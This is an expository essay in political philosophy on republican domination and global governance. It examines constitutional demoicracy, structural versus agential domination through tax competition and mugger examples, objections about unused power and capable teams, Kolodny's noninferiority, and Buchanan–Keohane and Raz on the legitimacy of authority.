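The historical model in *The Philadelphian system* is the American Union between 1787 and 1861. The states avoided both war among themselves and rule by a strong centre. They kept their own militias, and the federal government had only a small army. The Union is good evidence that a system between anarchy and empire can exist, but it is an uncomfortable model for republicans because its limits on central power also protected slavery. By 1860 nearly four million people were slaves. For seventy years, the governments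 had restrained each other fairly well while leaving in place the worst domination inside their borders. The Union broke down in a civil war, and slavery ended only after the federal government had raised enormous armies.

Martí's republic is supposed to protect individuals as well as states, so it would need power to act inside its member states, including the strong ones. A body powerful enough to make the United States or China cut its emissions could make a weaker state such as Bolivia do almost anything.

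### A constitution for separate peoples

Constitutional demoicracy, a more recent proposal, is an attempt to have binding global institutions without giving them so much power. It extends demoicracy, the European idea of joint government by separate peoples, to the whole world. People would still depend mainly on their own states for their rights. The states would form a union to deal only with threats to human rights that no state can handle alone, such as climate change or companies that move to wherever labour standards are lowest. The short list of human rights would cover what people need to set up and maintain their own republic, including some political influence and enough resources that they do not depend on anyone's goodwill for food, basic healthcare or education.

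National parliaments would control the union in place of ministers and diplomats, perhaps by sending members to an assembly attached to the World Trade Organization. Votes could depend on each people's stake in a decision as well as its size, so Bangladeshis, for instance, would have extra weight on climate policy. Decisions would need a large majority or a consensus, to prevent the same countries from losing every time. A world court of human rights, or several regional courts, could strike down a national rule but would normally let the country write a new one. Charters would limit what each agency may do, and a state that thought an agency had gone too far could ask a court to give the power back.

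A member could leave only if the union was causing a serious and systematic injustice, every other remedy had failed, and its departure would not do grave injustice to others. Someone has to decide whether a member meets these conditions. If a court of the union decides, a dominated member needs the union's permission to leave, but if the member decides, it can threaten to leave whenever it dislikes a policy.

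Joining the union raises a similar problem. The union could not annex a reluctant democracy, but its members could impose economic sanctions, and a small country that joined to avoid them would have had no real choice. Requiring consensus would also give free riders back the veto that Martí wants to take from them. Individuals could appeal to a court, but they would otherwise still have influence only through their national parliaments. They could challenge what the union did more easily than propose something new, so Bohman would probably find the scheme lacking.

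### Three aims that conflict

It may be impossible to design a global institution that satisfies every republican concern. Ronzoni (2017), in *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, says such institutions should avoid excessive concentrations of power, bring informal and unequal power under institutional control, and encourage active, vigilant citizens. She finds that these aims often conflict, and that at the global level they do not settle the choice between a world of states, a cosmopolitan order and something else.

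Tax competition, for example, gives multinational companies informal power over governments. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals, but they left each government to apply it. In June 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules, after Congress had considered a retaliatory tax. The agreement on a minimum tax left the companies' informal power largely intact because nobody could make the United States, the strongest state, comply.

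Suppose states created a world tax authority that even strong governments could not ignore. It would need to see companies' accounts in every country, decide how much of their profit each country may tax, and penalise governments that undercut the agreed rate. Companies could no longer play one government off against another. But a poor country's budget might depend on how the authority divided the profits, and a finance minister who needed a favourable ruling would have reason to stay on good terms with its officials. The same powers that let the authority control companies would let it dominate governments. Citizens would also find it hard to monitor a remote body that applied very technical rules.

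States could divide the work among an agency that sets the rules, another that inspects accounts, and a court that hears appeals. This would make abuse harder, but it would also give companies more places to lobby and citizens more bodies to follow. Ronzoni recommends balancing the three aims, though she allows that one may deserve priority in some circumstances. She also sees a modest case for gradual reform, since people can reverse a small change that turns out badly. A new reporting rule is easier to reverse than a new authority, which will soon have staff to defend it and governments that depend on it.

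### Trusting states and trusting global bodies

Transnational republicans and statists disagree largely about how far to trust states to act for their members. Statists think that a state controlled by its citizens can represent them abroad, and that the best way to help people without such a state is to help them get one. Transnational republicans are concerned about the people who would have to wait for one, including the subjects of dictators, minorities that are always outvoted, and foreigners who live under a government they cannot vote for.

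*The Domination of States* argues that outsiders who dominate even an unrepresentative state also dominate its people, at least in their basic power to constitute their own political order. If this is right, a global agency that bypassed a dictator to reach his subjects could dominate them too, unless they had some control over the agency.

Statists doubt that people could keep that control. In *Antipower, Agency, and the Republican Case for Global Institutional Pluralism*, Macdonald explains how any organised group can escape the control of the people who created it. They set it up to pursue shared goals, but to be useful it must be able to form plans and act on them, which gives it some independence from its members. The members may then find that they no longer take part in its decisions and are merely subject to them, much like outsiders.

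Macdonald's remedy is what Pettit once called antipower, understood by Macdonald as organised social action that can resist public power. Good institutions can help antipower develop, but it also depends on material and cultural conditions that institutions do not create. Because these conditions vary so much across the world, Macdonald prefers a loose plurality of global institutions to a single structure.

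A state's diplomats may lose touch with voters as easily as the staff of a world agency. But most democracies have newspapers, parties and unions with long practice in opposing their government, and global bodies face much less organised opposition. Bohman thinks that publics can form in response to power. Early modern censorship helped readers and writers to see themselves as a public, and he expects online networks to do something similar for people under global institutions. The Bolivian dispute gives him some support, since campaigners in several countries may have helped persuade the company to drop its claim. But any influence they had came from embarrassing the company's owners, and they had no right to make the tribunal hear them.

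## The case that the global order itself dominates

The Bolivian campaigners had a company they could publicly shame, but much of the pressure on poor countries comes from markets and rules that no single company or government controls. Some political theorists think the worst domination in the world is of this kind, and that republicans overlook it because they look for a master. On their structural view, domination can lie in the rules and social positions that shape how people and states deal with each other. Defenders of the agential view reply that bad rules can expose people to domination, but only persons and organised groups can dominate.

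### Why Pettit looks for an agent

Pettit thinks that only agents can dominate, but he uses the term "structural domination" for living under arrangements that help agents to dominate. For instance, a law that gives husbands control of their wives' property makes it easier for the husbands to dominate their wives, but the husbands are still the ones who dominate. Frank Lovett also ties domination to agents. Even in what he calls decentralised domination, the agents are the complete set of masters.

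There are good reasons for this restriction. A drought can narrow a farmer's choices as much as a landlord can, but only the landlord is someone the farmer has to stay on good terms with. A complaint of domination is also usually about someone, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it may also be about institutions that make domination possible.

Even with this restriction, Pettit cares about structures. He says that relieving domination by agents will often mean tackling structures first. For example, a republican who wanted to protect wives would reform marriage law, because reasoning with each husband separately would leave the husbands' power unchanged.

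### Whom does a mugger dominate?

A mugger in a park points a gun at a passer-by and demands her valuables. Pettit counts this as domination. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, asks whom the mugger dominates and finds both obvious answers unsatisfactory. If the capacity to interfere is enough, he dominates everyone within range, including a sunbather who has not noticed him. If he dominates only the person at gunpoint, domination depends on actual interference, and republicans lose the claim that distinguished their view, that a kind master dominates his slaves even if he never interferes with them.

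Pettit can narrow the group somewhat. On his account, an agent dominates others only if it has the power ready to use and knows that it has it. A mugger who left his gun at home therefore dominates nobody, and neither does one who hasn't yet noticed a walker at the far end of the park. Gädeke thinks these conditions reduce the number of victims but don't resolve the dilemma.

Gädeke's own answer depends on the society around the park. Where the police and courts deal with muggers effectively, the mugger's power is opportunistic, lasting only while nobody turns up to stop him. He is dangerous and restricts his victim's choices, but he does not lower her standing as a person. Gädeke then imagines a sexist society that tolerates men who mug women. There his power over women is robust, because it does not depend on how strong he is, whether his victim knows self-defence, or whether anyone is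 watching. He dominates the women he has noticed. He could shoot the men just as easily, but he would be punished for it, so he does not dominate them.

The mugger owes this power to other people, such as officers who ignore complaints and neighbours who blame the victim. Gädeke calls them peripheral agents. They do not themselves dominate the woman, but without them he could not do so either. (She sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien strong enough to need nobody's support.)

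Pettit could accept much of this, since he too traces a husband's power to the law. He and Gädeke disagree about a woman in the sexist society who lives and works only among women, so that no man is in a position to interfere with her. Pettit holds that she is at risk of domination but does not yet suffer it. Gädeke holds that the woman already suffers "systemic domination", because sexist norms still determine her standing and she has no authority to challenge or reinterpret them. On Gädeke's view, she depends on the accumulated will of everyone who sustains those norms.

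The example makes it hard to deny that the woman has an inferior status. It is less clear that she is unfree in the republican sense, because nobody can decide to use an accumulated will. Gädeke herself denies that the system has any power apart from the people acting within it. Her theory therefore still involves agents, and differs from Pettit's mainly in allowing that someone may suffer domination even when none of those agents is her dominator.

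### From the park to the world economy

A lack of rules can disempower people, just as bad rules can. Gädeke says that in a state of nature the strong would dominate precisely because no institutions made people equals. *The Domination of States* applies similar reasoning to the international economy, which nobody has enough capacity to regulate, and concludes that states and individuals suffer domination on a large scale as a result.

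Miriam Ronzoni had already made a related argument using John Rawls's idea of background justice. Rawls pointed out that a long series of bargains, each fair in itself, can leave people so unequal that their later bargains are no longer fair. The parties to any one bargain can hardly prevent this, so a society needs institutions, such as taxes and inheritance rules, that keep correcting the conditions under which everyone bargains.

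In *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice*, Ronzoni (2009) asks whether the world now needs such institutions too. She needs to show only that states and companies deal with each other from positions of unequal power that nothing keeps in check, not that an unjust global structure already exists. Her potential examples are tax competition, company relocations and tariffs that rise with each stage of processing, which can make it easier for a country to export cocoa beans than chocolate.

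This is an argument about injustice, and a reader could accept it while denying that the injustice makes anyone unfree. But it explains how individually innocent choices can cause serious harm, and the structural view needs that explanation.

Mark Rigstad criticises Pettit's law of peoples on structural grounds. He thinks Pettit treats peoples as more separate than they are, overrates what a self-sufficient state can do for its citizens' freedom, and recognises domination only where identifiable agents impose it. These complaints support each other. If peoples were separate and their states could mostly look after them, identifiable agents would usually be responsible for trouble from abroad. The more entangled their economies become, the more of their troubles will result from many people's combined decisions.

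Two other critics widen the idea of domination. *Domination and Global Political Justice* (Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore) explains that Amy Allen treats arbitrary interference as only one of its four dimensions. The others concern who sets the agenda of institutions, what shapes people's interests, and how people come to occupy the social positions from which they act. A finance minister who regards a competitive tax rate as simply good government might be an example of the last two. Rainer Forst counts people as dominated when they live under an order that nobody can properly justify to them, and also when they have no institutions in which to demand a justification. The second condition is especially relevant to markets, where a country that loses out may have nowhere to take its complaint.

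### A tax cut that nobody demanded

Suppose a large, poor country taxes company profits at 30 per cent and collects 3 billion dollars a year on profits of 10 billion. Its neighbours charge 20 per cent. No company makes a threat, and no neighbour wants to control the country. But officials expect that at 30 per cent, investors looking for better returns will move 4 billion dollars of profits elsewhere, leaving 1.8 billion in revenue. At 20 per cent, the country would keep the companies and collect 2 billion. The government cuts the rate to 20 per cent and cancels the rural clinics it had promised.

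The neighbours may then cut their own rates, and all of the countries could end up with roughly the same companies as before but less revenue. Small countries can do better. A country with only 200 million dollars in reported profits could cut its rate from 30 to 10 per cent, attract another billion in profits, and double its revenue from 60 to 120 million. According to a review of Peter Dietsch's *Catching Capital* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the main winners from tax competition include Luxembourg, Switzerland and Singapore, and the losers are large poor countries, though some small poor countries such as Panama also gain. Love argues in *Profit shifting and tax competition policy* that tax competition and profit shifting by multinationals are together a global injustice and not just a cause of inequality.

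If a single manufacturer earned most of the profits, Pettit could easily explain the case as domination. In his view, a company dominates if it knows it could get its way by threatening to relocate, even if it never makes the threat.

A dominator is much harder to find when the investors are hundreds of companies and many thousands of shareholders. None of them could do the country much harm by leaving alone. They cannot decide together whether to leave, so they are not an organised group either. Lovett's complete set of masters does not fit them well, because no member of the set is a master. A strict agential theorist has to conclude that the investors do not dominate the country, whatever else is wrong with its situation.

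The investors might still have power over it. The political theorist Brian Barry warned against confusing people who get what they want by exercising power with people who get it without doing anything. The investors seem merely lucky, since the tax came down without any action on their part. But Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, defends the idea that agents can have structural power. That idea conflicts with two common intuitions, that power works only through intentional action and that its holder must help to cause the result.

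The tax example gives Abizadeh's side some support. If the investors had cared more about good roads and healthy workers than about tax, they would have stayed at 30 per cent and the government would have kept the rate. Policy would have followed their wishes either way, which looks like more than luck. But no investor could choose to use or withhold this power, as a master can, so a minister who persuaded one of them to be patient would gain almost nothing.

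Gädeke starts from the country's position instead of the investors'. Companies can move their profits easily because of rules about where a company resides for tax purposes, which country may tax which profits, and how freely money crosses borders. If those rules regularly leave countries like this one weak, and the country has no real say in changing them, on her account its people suffer systemic domination even though nobody is trying to control them.

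On either account, the tax cut matters because of what it does to people, such as a villager who has lost a clinic. Under Pettit's tough-luck test, she can in one respect attribute the loss to bad luck, because no hostile or indifferent will lies behind it. But the test also requires that citizens share control of the system, and neither she nor her fellow citizens imposed the terms of international taxation. Pettit designed the test for decisions within a state, where shared control and the absence of an alien will tend to go together. In the tax example only the second is present, and his theory does not clearly settle which matters more.

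### Misfortune and unfreedom

Critics of the structural view worry that it counts misfortune as unfreedom. A fall in the world price of copper can close as many clinics as a tax cut, and it too results from many people's choices. Gädeke partly answers this worry by comparing social norms with language. A language constrains all its speakers, but it usually does not empower some at the expense of others, and all of them can help change it. So the size of a loss does not determine whether it involves domination.

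Germany loses revenue to tax competition, but it has long belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that wrote much of the international tax rulebook. A poor country outside the group may lose less money and have the stronger complaint. Panama might have a complaint too, despite gaining from tax competition, if it had no say in the rules. It would then be a little like a slave who does well under a kind master, though it would also be adding to the pressure on its neighbours. Gädeke allows for such cases, since one person can hold a dominating position in one respect and a dominated position in another.

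A fall in the copper price might still count as domination if tariffs that rise with each stage of processing had kept a country from doing anything with its copper except export it raw. Poor countries have less say than rich ones in nearly every set of economic rules, so almost any setback they suffer could count as partly domination. Used so broadly, the word would be little help in deciding which setbacks most need attention. Someone who reserves it for domination by agents can still call other setbacks unjust, as Ronzoni does.

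The agential view seems weakest on powers that nobody planned. Its defenders can reply that they want to change any structure that makes domination likely. A tax cut, for instance, may leave a government short of revenue, so that it has to borrow and its lender may then dominate it. That is a good reason to act early, but this reply treats the tax cut mainly as a warning of future domination, when the citizens have already lost control over whether to pay for clinics.

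The example also involves more agents than it first seems to. Governments wrote the tax rules and could rewrite them. When a strong state threatens others to stop them from applying a minimum tax, as the United States Congress considered doing in 2025, an agential theorist can identify that state as an ordinary dominator. A power that nobody planned can therefore become a strong state's power once that state uses threats to block a remedy others have proposed.

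### Who has to answer for it

If the order has no single dominator, it is hard to say whom the citizens of the poor country can hold responsible. In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke (2021) criticizes assigning responsibility purely by who produced the outcome, who has the capacity to help, or who has a social connection to the injustice. She worries that people may reproduce domination while trying to end it, as a rich country might if it used its greater capacity to take charge of reform.

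*Who Should Fight Domination?* proposes separating moral responsibility for how someone acts under a dominating structure from political responsibility for keeping the structure going. Dominators, peripheral agents and the dominated all share political responsibility, and they should try to undermine the positions they occupy rather than simply use them. Bystanders who play no part in the structure have a more limited duty to support the struggle against domination.

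In the tax example, a fund manager who moves money to a country with lower taxes may have done nothing that deserves punishment, but would have reason to support rules that made the move less profitable. The poor country also bears some responsibility, because its tax cut puts pressure on its neighbours. This describes tax competition fairly, but responsibility spread so widely is very difficult to enforce, since no court could try the world's savers. Governments are easier to hold to account, because a fairly small number of them could change the rules together and their voters can ask why they have not.

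### Restraining rulers or rewriting rules

Pettit proposes that states combine, as mineral-rich countries might do to stop mining companies from playing them off against each other. If the poor country and its neighbours all agreed to charge 30 per cent, the companies would have fewer alternatives.

Gädeke's treatment of the mugger suggests a limit to coalitions of poor states as a remedy. A woman with a gun might deter a particular mugger, but she would still live in a society that lets men mug women. A coalition would likewise strengthen its members without changing the rules they bargain under.

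Gädeke recommends common institutions in which all states have equal standing. *The Domination of States* describes sovereignty as relational, so a state may gain control over its affairs by joining bodies that regulate the pressures on it, even though it gives up some exclusive authority. Such a body might let countries tax a company's profits according to where it has its workers and customers, so that moving profits on paper would save the company no tax.

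Some philosophers would also allow a government to cut its tax rate only if it would want the cut even if it attracted no foreign capital. The poor country in the example would fail that test. It would have to keep a rate it could not afford to keep on its own, so the rule would be fair to it only if other countries followed it too.

Governments have begun to argue about who should write these rules. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly, on a proposal from African countries, voted to start work on a convention on international tax cooperation, which would move some of the rule-making to a body where every state has a vote. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.

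The dispute also affects what outsiders may do about a bad government. Pettit thinks some dominating control over an illegitimate state may be welcome if it helps the state's people. *The Domination of States* replies that if rebels under such control overthrew a dictator and tried to set up a state that dominated nobody, they could go only as far as the outsider permitted.

An outsider that decides alone that its control does the people more good than harm is already acting as their master. Domination is also a continuing relationship, unlike a single act of interference, so an outsider cannot use it for one good purpose and then end it. Gädeke would still permit intervention under common institutions that control the intervener. But people facing a massacre may not be able to wait for such institutions, and joint action by several states on established standards, which Pettit requires,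 may be the most that anyone can arrange in time.

It is easier to give people a right to contest a ruler's decisions than a right to contest the rules themselves. A court can hear a complaint about an agency's decision or a company's threat, because there is a decision to overturn and someone to defend it. If the villagers took their government to court over the clinics, its lawyers could truthfully say that it had chosen the best option available. The hearing would not get the villagers a clinic. For that, they would need a way to reopen the international tax rules, which their own courts cannot change.

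## Objections to judging authority by unused power

Republicans hold that people are dominated if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if nobody has done so. Many philosophers reject this view. Some think unused power matters only to the extent that someone is likely to use it, and others argue that if unused power were enough for domination, nobody could ever escape it.

### How likely is interference?

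Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend freedom as non-interference, but they do not think the kind master's slave is fully free. Boccacci (2023) sets out their reasons in *Domination and Freedom*. Carter argues that having a master makes it more likely that someone will interfere with the slave in future. Kramer looks at combinations of actions. The slave may be able to speak his mind, and may be able to avoid a whipping, but he cannot do both if speaking his mind would enrage his master.

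A slave who flatters his master may lower his risk of a whipping, but on Kramer's account he is still less free than someone who can avoid one without flattering anybody. This weakens the republican complaint that, if freedom is non-interference, slaves can become free by flattering their masters.

The two sides therefore often agree about who is free. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, points out that this could be because domination and exposure to interference are the same thing, or because they are separate things that usually occur together. If they are separate, it should be possible to find one without the other, and Kramer's gentle giant looks like such a case. He is strong enough to do whatever he likes to a nearby community, but he has no wish to, and he goes off to live alone on a hill. Kramer thinks it odd to say that the giant makes his neighbours less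 free. Republicans can answer that he dominates them because he could come back whenever he liked.

According to Goldwater, Carter and Kramer concede that their view makes interference with a slave a matter of probability, so a slave's lack of freedom depends on facts about his master. Pettit thinks slavery and unfreedom are more closely connected than that.

### Two authorities compared

Suppose a regional authority reviews 10,000 fishing licences a year and can cancel any of them. Under one arrangement, ruler A, whom nobody can challenge, makes the decisions and gets 0.1 per cent wrong. Under another, authority B makes them and gets 5 per cent wrong, but allows appeals that correct 80 per cent of the errors.

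A wrongs 10 skippers a year. B wrongs 500 and gives 400 of them their licences back on appeal, which leaves 100, so a skipper is ten times as likely to end up with a wrong decision under B. The 400 who win may also have lost months of fishing while they waited. B's appeals would have to correct 98 per cent of its errors to match A. Anyone who cares only about the probability of being wronged should choose A.

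Republicans favour B because of the probability that concerns them, which Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. The chance that an official deliberately wrongs someone is the chance that he wants to multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he tries. Carter and Kramer are interested in the product, whereas Lovett and Pettit want institutions to make success unlikely, however likely the official is to try. If A wanted to wrong a skipper, he would succeed every time. A hostile official in B would succeed about one time in five, provided that the appeals worked as well against malice as against mistakes.

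The verdict for A depends on his error rate staying at 0.1 per cent. Suppose instead that either authority might turn hostile in a given year and then decide wrongly half the time. In a hostile year, A would wrong 50 per cent of skippers, while B's appeals would still work, leaving 10 per cent with a wrong decision. If both are equally likely to turn hostile, A stops being the safer choice once that chance exceeds about 2.2 per cent a year, which is not a high risk for a ruler whom nobody can challenge. Much of the case for appeals therefore needs no special theory of freedom, since people who care only about being wronged have good reason to want protection in case the ruler is replaced or turns against them.

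But republicans would still prefer B if the chance were one in a million. This verdict assumes that living at A's mercy is bad enough in itself to outweigh 90 more wrong decisions a year. It also assumes that B cannot overrule or ignore its appeal body, and that the skippers share control of the whole arrangement. Otherwise they would be at B's mercy too.

Ninety livelihoods are a lot to give up for this, and republicans need not say the exchange is worth it. Since they separate legitimacy from justice, they can hold that B has the better claim to rule while A treats people better, and leave open which the skippers should choose. The right choice may well be different for fishing licences than for parking permits. Boccacci defends a related compromise, in which domination does not reduce how much freedom people have but makes that freedom worth less to them. A skipper under A could then do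 as much as one under B, or more, and still have something to complain about.

### Groups that could combine

Thomas Simpson's objection is more radical, because he argues that B's skippers cannot escape domination either. He imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave on his own, but any two could do it together. In one version, one master wants to interfere and the others refuse to help. The slave plainly depends on those two, since either could ruin him by changing his mind. In another version, all three are kind, so two masters would have to turn against him instead of one, but he would still be wise to keep them friendly.

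Simpson then applies the same reasoning to a village in India. A Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the caste system, is drawing water from a well that upper castes also use. An angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him, so the Dalit's safety depends on the bystanders. If everyone in the village later comes to reject caste, the Dalit can draw water without worrying, but only because his neighbours' convictions have changed, and Pettit denies that other people's good intentions can make anyone free. Simpson concludes that everyone in society, including presidents and generals, is at the mercy of groups that might form against them.

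Pettit could answer that only a single person or an organised body can dominate. Simpson replies that Pettit himself needs unorganised groups to have power, because he relies on the people to resist a state that exceeds its limits, and no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Holidaymakers on a beach can rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain, and they seem to have this power before anyone has linked arms. Citizens are dominated whether or not groups have powers before they form. If groups do have them, the three kind masters have the power to interfere with their slave, and if they do not, the people have no power over the state.

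Niko Kolodny makes a related argument in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*. According to Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025), Kolodny attributes two features to domination: any will can dominate, including the will of a group, and the mere ability to interfere is enough. Since some group could always combine against a person, he argues, nobody can escape domination. *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) argues that freedom is impossible under a neighbouring theory, which Christian List and Laura Valentini had placed midway between the liberal and republican views.

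### A gang that does not exist yet

Lovett and Pettit answer with the case of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people who live nearby could overpower her. But even if two of them, strangers to each other, both wanted to, they could not do it as things stand. Each would have to know that the other was willing, and know that the other knew it, and both would have to see a way to do it, such as a time and place to meet. Finding out is risky, because in a reasonably healthy society the person approached will probably be horrified. Lovett and Pettit call a group that meets these conditions a capable team. They agree that a capable team can dominate people without ever acting, and give the example of white customers in a café in the segregated American South, each of whom knows that the rest would help throw out a Black customer.

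Pettit has since made this point by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. An existing agent may be able to interfere with someone, or an agent with that ability could come into existence. Someone is under another's power now only in the first case. The second is a danger that people should worry about in proportion to its likelihood.

This seems right about the jogger, but less obviously right about the village, where the neighbours' decency is a large part of what keeps them from forming a gang. Simpson would say that the man at the well still depends on their good will. But he does not depend on it as a slave depends on a master. Money keeps its value because people expect each other to accept it, and although everyone together could make it worthless, nobody is in a position to decide to. A settled norm against caste violence may be similar. A villager who wanted to start an attack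 would face the others' disapproval, which restrains him from outside even though nothing outside the village restrains the villagers as a whole.

Simpson concludes that freedom needs civic virtue, meaning that enough citizens must be unwilling to abuse each other. Lovett and Pettit's reply doesn't refute this. They would add that governments can make it harder for gangs to form, but their account also relies on norms that would disappear if people stopped caring about them.

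The case of the three masters remains awkward for republicans. Lovett and Pettit say that if the masters have not yet met the conditions for acting together, they do not dominate the slave. They admit that he may still have reason to fear and flatter them, because they could so easily become a capable team. This is consistent, since the eyeball test was meant only to show whether someone has enough protection against a power that already exists. But it means that a man may have to spend his life placating three people who do not dominate him, and republicans began by criticising a theory that could not explain what was wrong with such a life. To explain it here, they appeal to probability, as Carter would. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, judges that republican freedom may be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

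The reply is less convincing above the state. Governments are few, know a good deal about each other's aims, and have officials who talk constantly, so they can become capable teams far more easily than strangers near a park can. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states cut relations with Qatar within hours of each other and closed their borders and airspace to it. A small country may have several such teams around it at any time.

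### The people as a new master

Simpson and Kolodny also argue that a people strong enough to check the state must be strong enough to dominate each of its members. Lovett and Pettit deny that the first power entails the second. In a healthy democracy, someone who protests against an abuse of the constitution can expect support from many others, which civic groups know how to organise, while someone who calls for action against a random neighbour can expect opposition. The habits that make the people capable of resisting the government therefore make them less capable of persecuting an individual. Lovett and Pettit accept that a people may lack the power to resist where the government frightens citizens or citizens have stopped caring.

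In 2026 Pettit adds a distinction between groups that make plans and groups that only take them. A town council can consider any new problem and decide what to do. The lifesavers in his beach example have only a few ready plans, such as those for a swimmer caught in a current or one with cramp. He thinks the people are like the lifesavers. The constitution gives the people plans for voting, protesting and going to court, but none for picking on a particular citizen. Similarly, drivers control traffic together by following the rules of the road, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

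Kolodny objects that the people would not need to attack anyone themselves, because they could stop checking the state and let it attack them instead. Pettit replies that having a plan to do something together does not give people a plan to stop together. For example, each driver keeps left or right because the others do, and a driver who wanted everyone to give up the rule would have no way to arrange it.

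This is a good answer to the claim that the people must dominate individuals simply because they can check the state. But whether they do depends on which plans a constitution gives them, and some constitutions include dangerous ones. In Switzerland, 100,000 citizens can force a national vote on changing the constitution. The procedure is a check on government, and in 2009 a majority used it to ban the building of minarets. Swiss voters already had a plan to follow, so they did not need to become a new kind of agent. Pettit would presumably say that a constitution should put basic liberties beyond the reach of such votes. He would be right, but then his defence works only for well-designed popular power.

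The reply also has a consequence for supranational bodies that Lovett and Pettit do not discuss. People wronged by a global agency can rarely count on those in other countries to take up their case, and there are few established ways to do so. By Lovett and Pettit's conditions, then, the world's population is not a capable team, which means that nobody need fear it as a new master but also that it cannot control the agency.

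### Objecting to inferiority

Kolodny thinks republicans have noticed something important but misdescribed it. In *The Pecking Order*, a short account of his book, Kolodny (2024) proposes that people have a distinctive objection to being set beneath someone else in a social hierarchy. He calls the value behind this objection noninferiority, and Pettit calls it non-subordination.

Wilson (2024) reviews Kolodny's book in *The Pecking Order* and explains its argument. People can complain that others have failed to improve their situation, or that others have invaded their body or property. An ideal state could give no one grounds for either complaint, but most people would still think that its rule needed some special justification. Kolodny argues that this is because a state puts some people above others. People may rank above others by having more power or authority, or by receiving more regard,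 such as courtesy and a readiness to serve their interests.

Kolodny uses what he calls tempering factors to explain why many hierarchies are harmless. A flight attendant's authority matters little because it ends when the plane lands. Other hierarchies matter less because people can easily leave them, or because those involved are equals in some other relationship. States lack most of these features, so their officials need to meet further conditions. For example, officials should have no more discretion than their job requires, and citizens should have equal opportunity to influence what officials do.

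In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit reads Kolodny as holding that greater power subordinates someone only when the stronger party uses or welcomes it or the weaker party submits to it. On this view, if Torvald regretted his power and never used it, and Nora ignored it, he would not subordinate her. Kolodny would then have much less reason than a republican to change the law. Kolodny can partly answer this objection, because a society with such a law probably gives husbands more regard than wives, whatever Torvald feels.

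Pettit similarly worries that Kolodny's theory would demand too little of the state if officials could avoid subordinating citizens just by choosing to behave well. Wilson's account suggests that the theory also requires that the people be able to decide who holds office, overrule officials, and give them instructions that they follow. Yet, as Pettit points out, Kolodny leaves open whether a state could avoid subordinating people without giving them equal influence, which makes democracy less secure in his theory than in Pettit's.

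There is also a dispute about whether the two ideals are rivals. Icardi argues that Gädeke's structural view escapes Kolodny's objections because it does not treat every passing chance to interfere as domination. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny replies that it escapes them because it is a theory of hierarchy that Gädeke still calls a theory of domination. He regards domination as an unstable mixture of concerns about hierarchy and protection from invasion.

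The ideals differ most over rulers who are not individual human beings. Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to each other, so nobody can be inferior to the IMF itself. On his view, someone who objects to the IMF's power has to object to the people whose decisions it carries out. This focus on individuals can be an advantage. The United States holds about a sixth of the votes in the IMF, enough to block any decision that needs an 85 per cent majority. A Zambian might complain that Americans have far more influence than she does over an institution that shapes her country's budget. A republican would look mainly at whether the IMF has uncontrolled power over Zambia, and might pay less attention to who ranks above whom within the IMF.

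But suppose no human being decided what an authority did, because it ran on fixed procedures that nobody could alter, or on an AI system that nobody controlled. Kolodny's main complaint would no longer apply, because there would be no officials for anyone to rank below. He could still object if the authority harmed people or failed to help them, and he grants that there may be something objectionable about being subject to an alien power as such. Republicans would object as strongly as ever if the system counted as an agent.

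### Tests for global institutions

Other theorists judge global bodies by several standards at once. One of the most influential proposals is still *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. They think people call institutions legitimate or illegitimate largely to coordinate their support. They therefore argue that the standard should be higher than mere usefulness but lower than full justice, since people who waited for perfectly just institutions would have to do without useful ones.

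Buchanan and Keohane ask for the continuing consent of democratic states, together with three tests of what an institution does. It must not persistently violate the most basic human rights, it must provide benefits that no feasible and acceptable alternative would greatly exceed, and its conduct must roughly match its stated aims and procedures. They think the consent of states is not enough by itself, because many governments do not represent their people and weak ones often have little choice, and that global democracy is out of reach for now. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme shows how an institution can fail the third test. It was supposed to let Iraq sell oil only to meet its people's needs, but an inquiry found in 2005 that more than 2,000 companies had made illicit payments to the Iraqi government.

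Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution passes these tests, and they disagree about what global justice requires. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add that an institution must provide reliable, usable information and let outside groups challenge both its performance and the terms on which it is accountable. The World Bank could answer faithfully to its main donors and still fail this requirement if borrowers and independent critics could not question what the donors wanted.

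Ruler A could pass all three tests of performance and still fall short here. The skippers have been told that he errs in 0.1 per cent of cases, but because nobody can challenge his decisions, they would have trouble finding out if the true figure were 3 per cent. Even Carter and Kramer could accept this reason for wanting contestation, because it concerns how people know the probability of being wronged. It is weaker than the republican reason, however. If independent auditors could confirm A's record, and the skippers could question his aims and how he accounted for himself, Buchanan and Keohane might be satisfied even if he still made the final decision on every licence. Pettit would not be, because A could still decide each case as he pleased.

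### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz goes further in judging authority by how well it works. On his service conception, which he developed most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* in 1986, authorities exist to help people act on reasons they already have. One party normally has authority over a person who would follow those reasons better by accepting its directives as binding than by deciding alone. A good directive then replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons behind it. A skipper who obeyed a closed season only when she agreed with it would lose the benefit of relying on people who know more about fish stocks.

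Raz later added that someone has authority only over matters where getting the decision right is more important than deciding for oneself. People might end up with better spouses if an expert agency chose for them, but that would not give the agency authority over marriage. Even so, a ruler like A could have a great deal of authority on this view. If the skippers would misjudge 10 per cent of cases by themselves, they do better by following either A or B, and best by following A. The fact that no one can challenge A would count against him only to the extent that it made his decisions worse.

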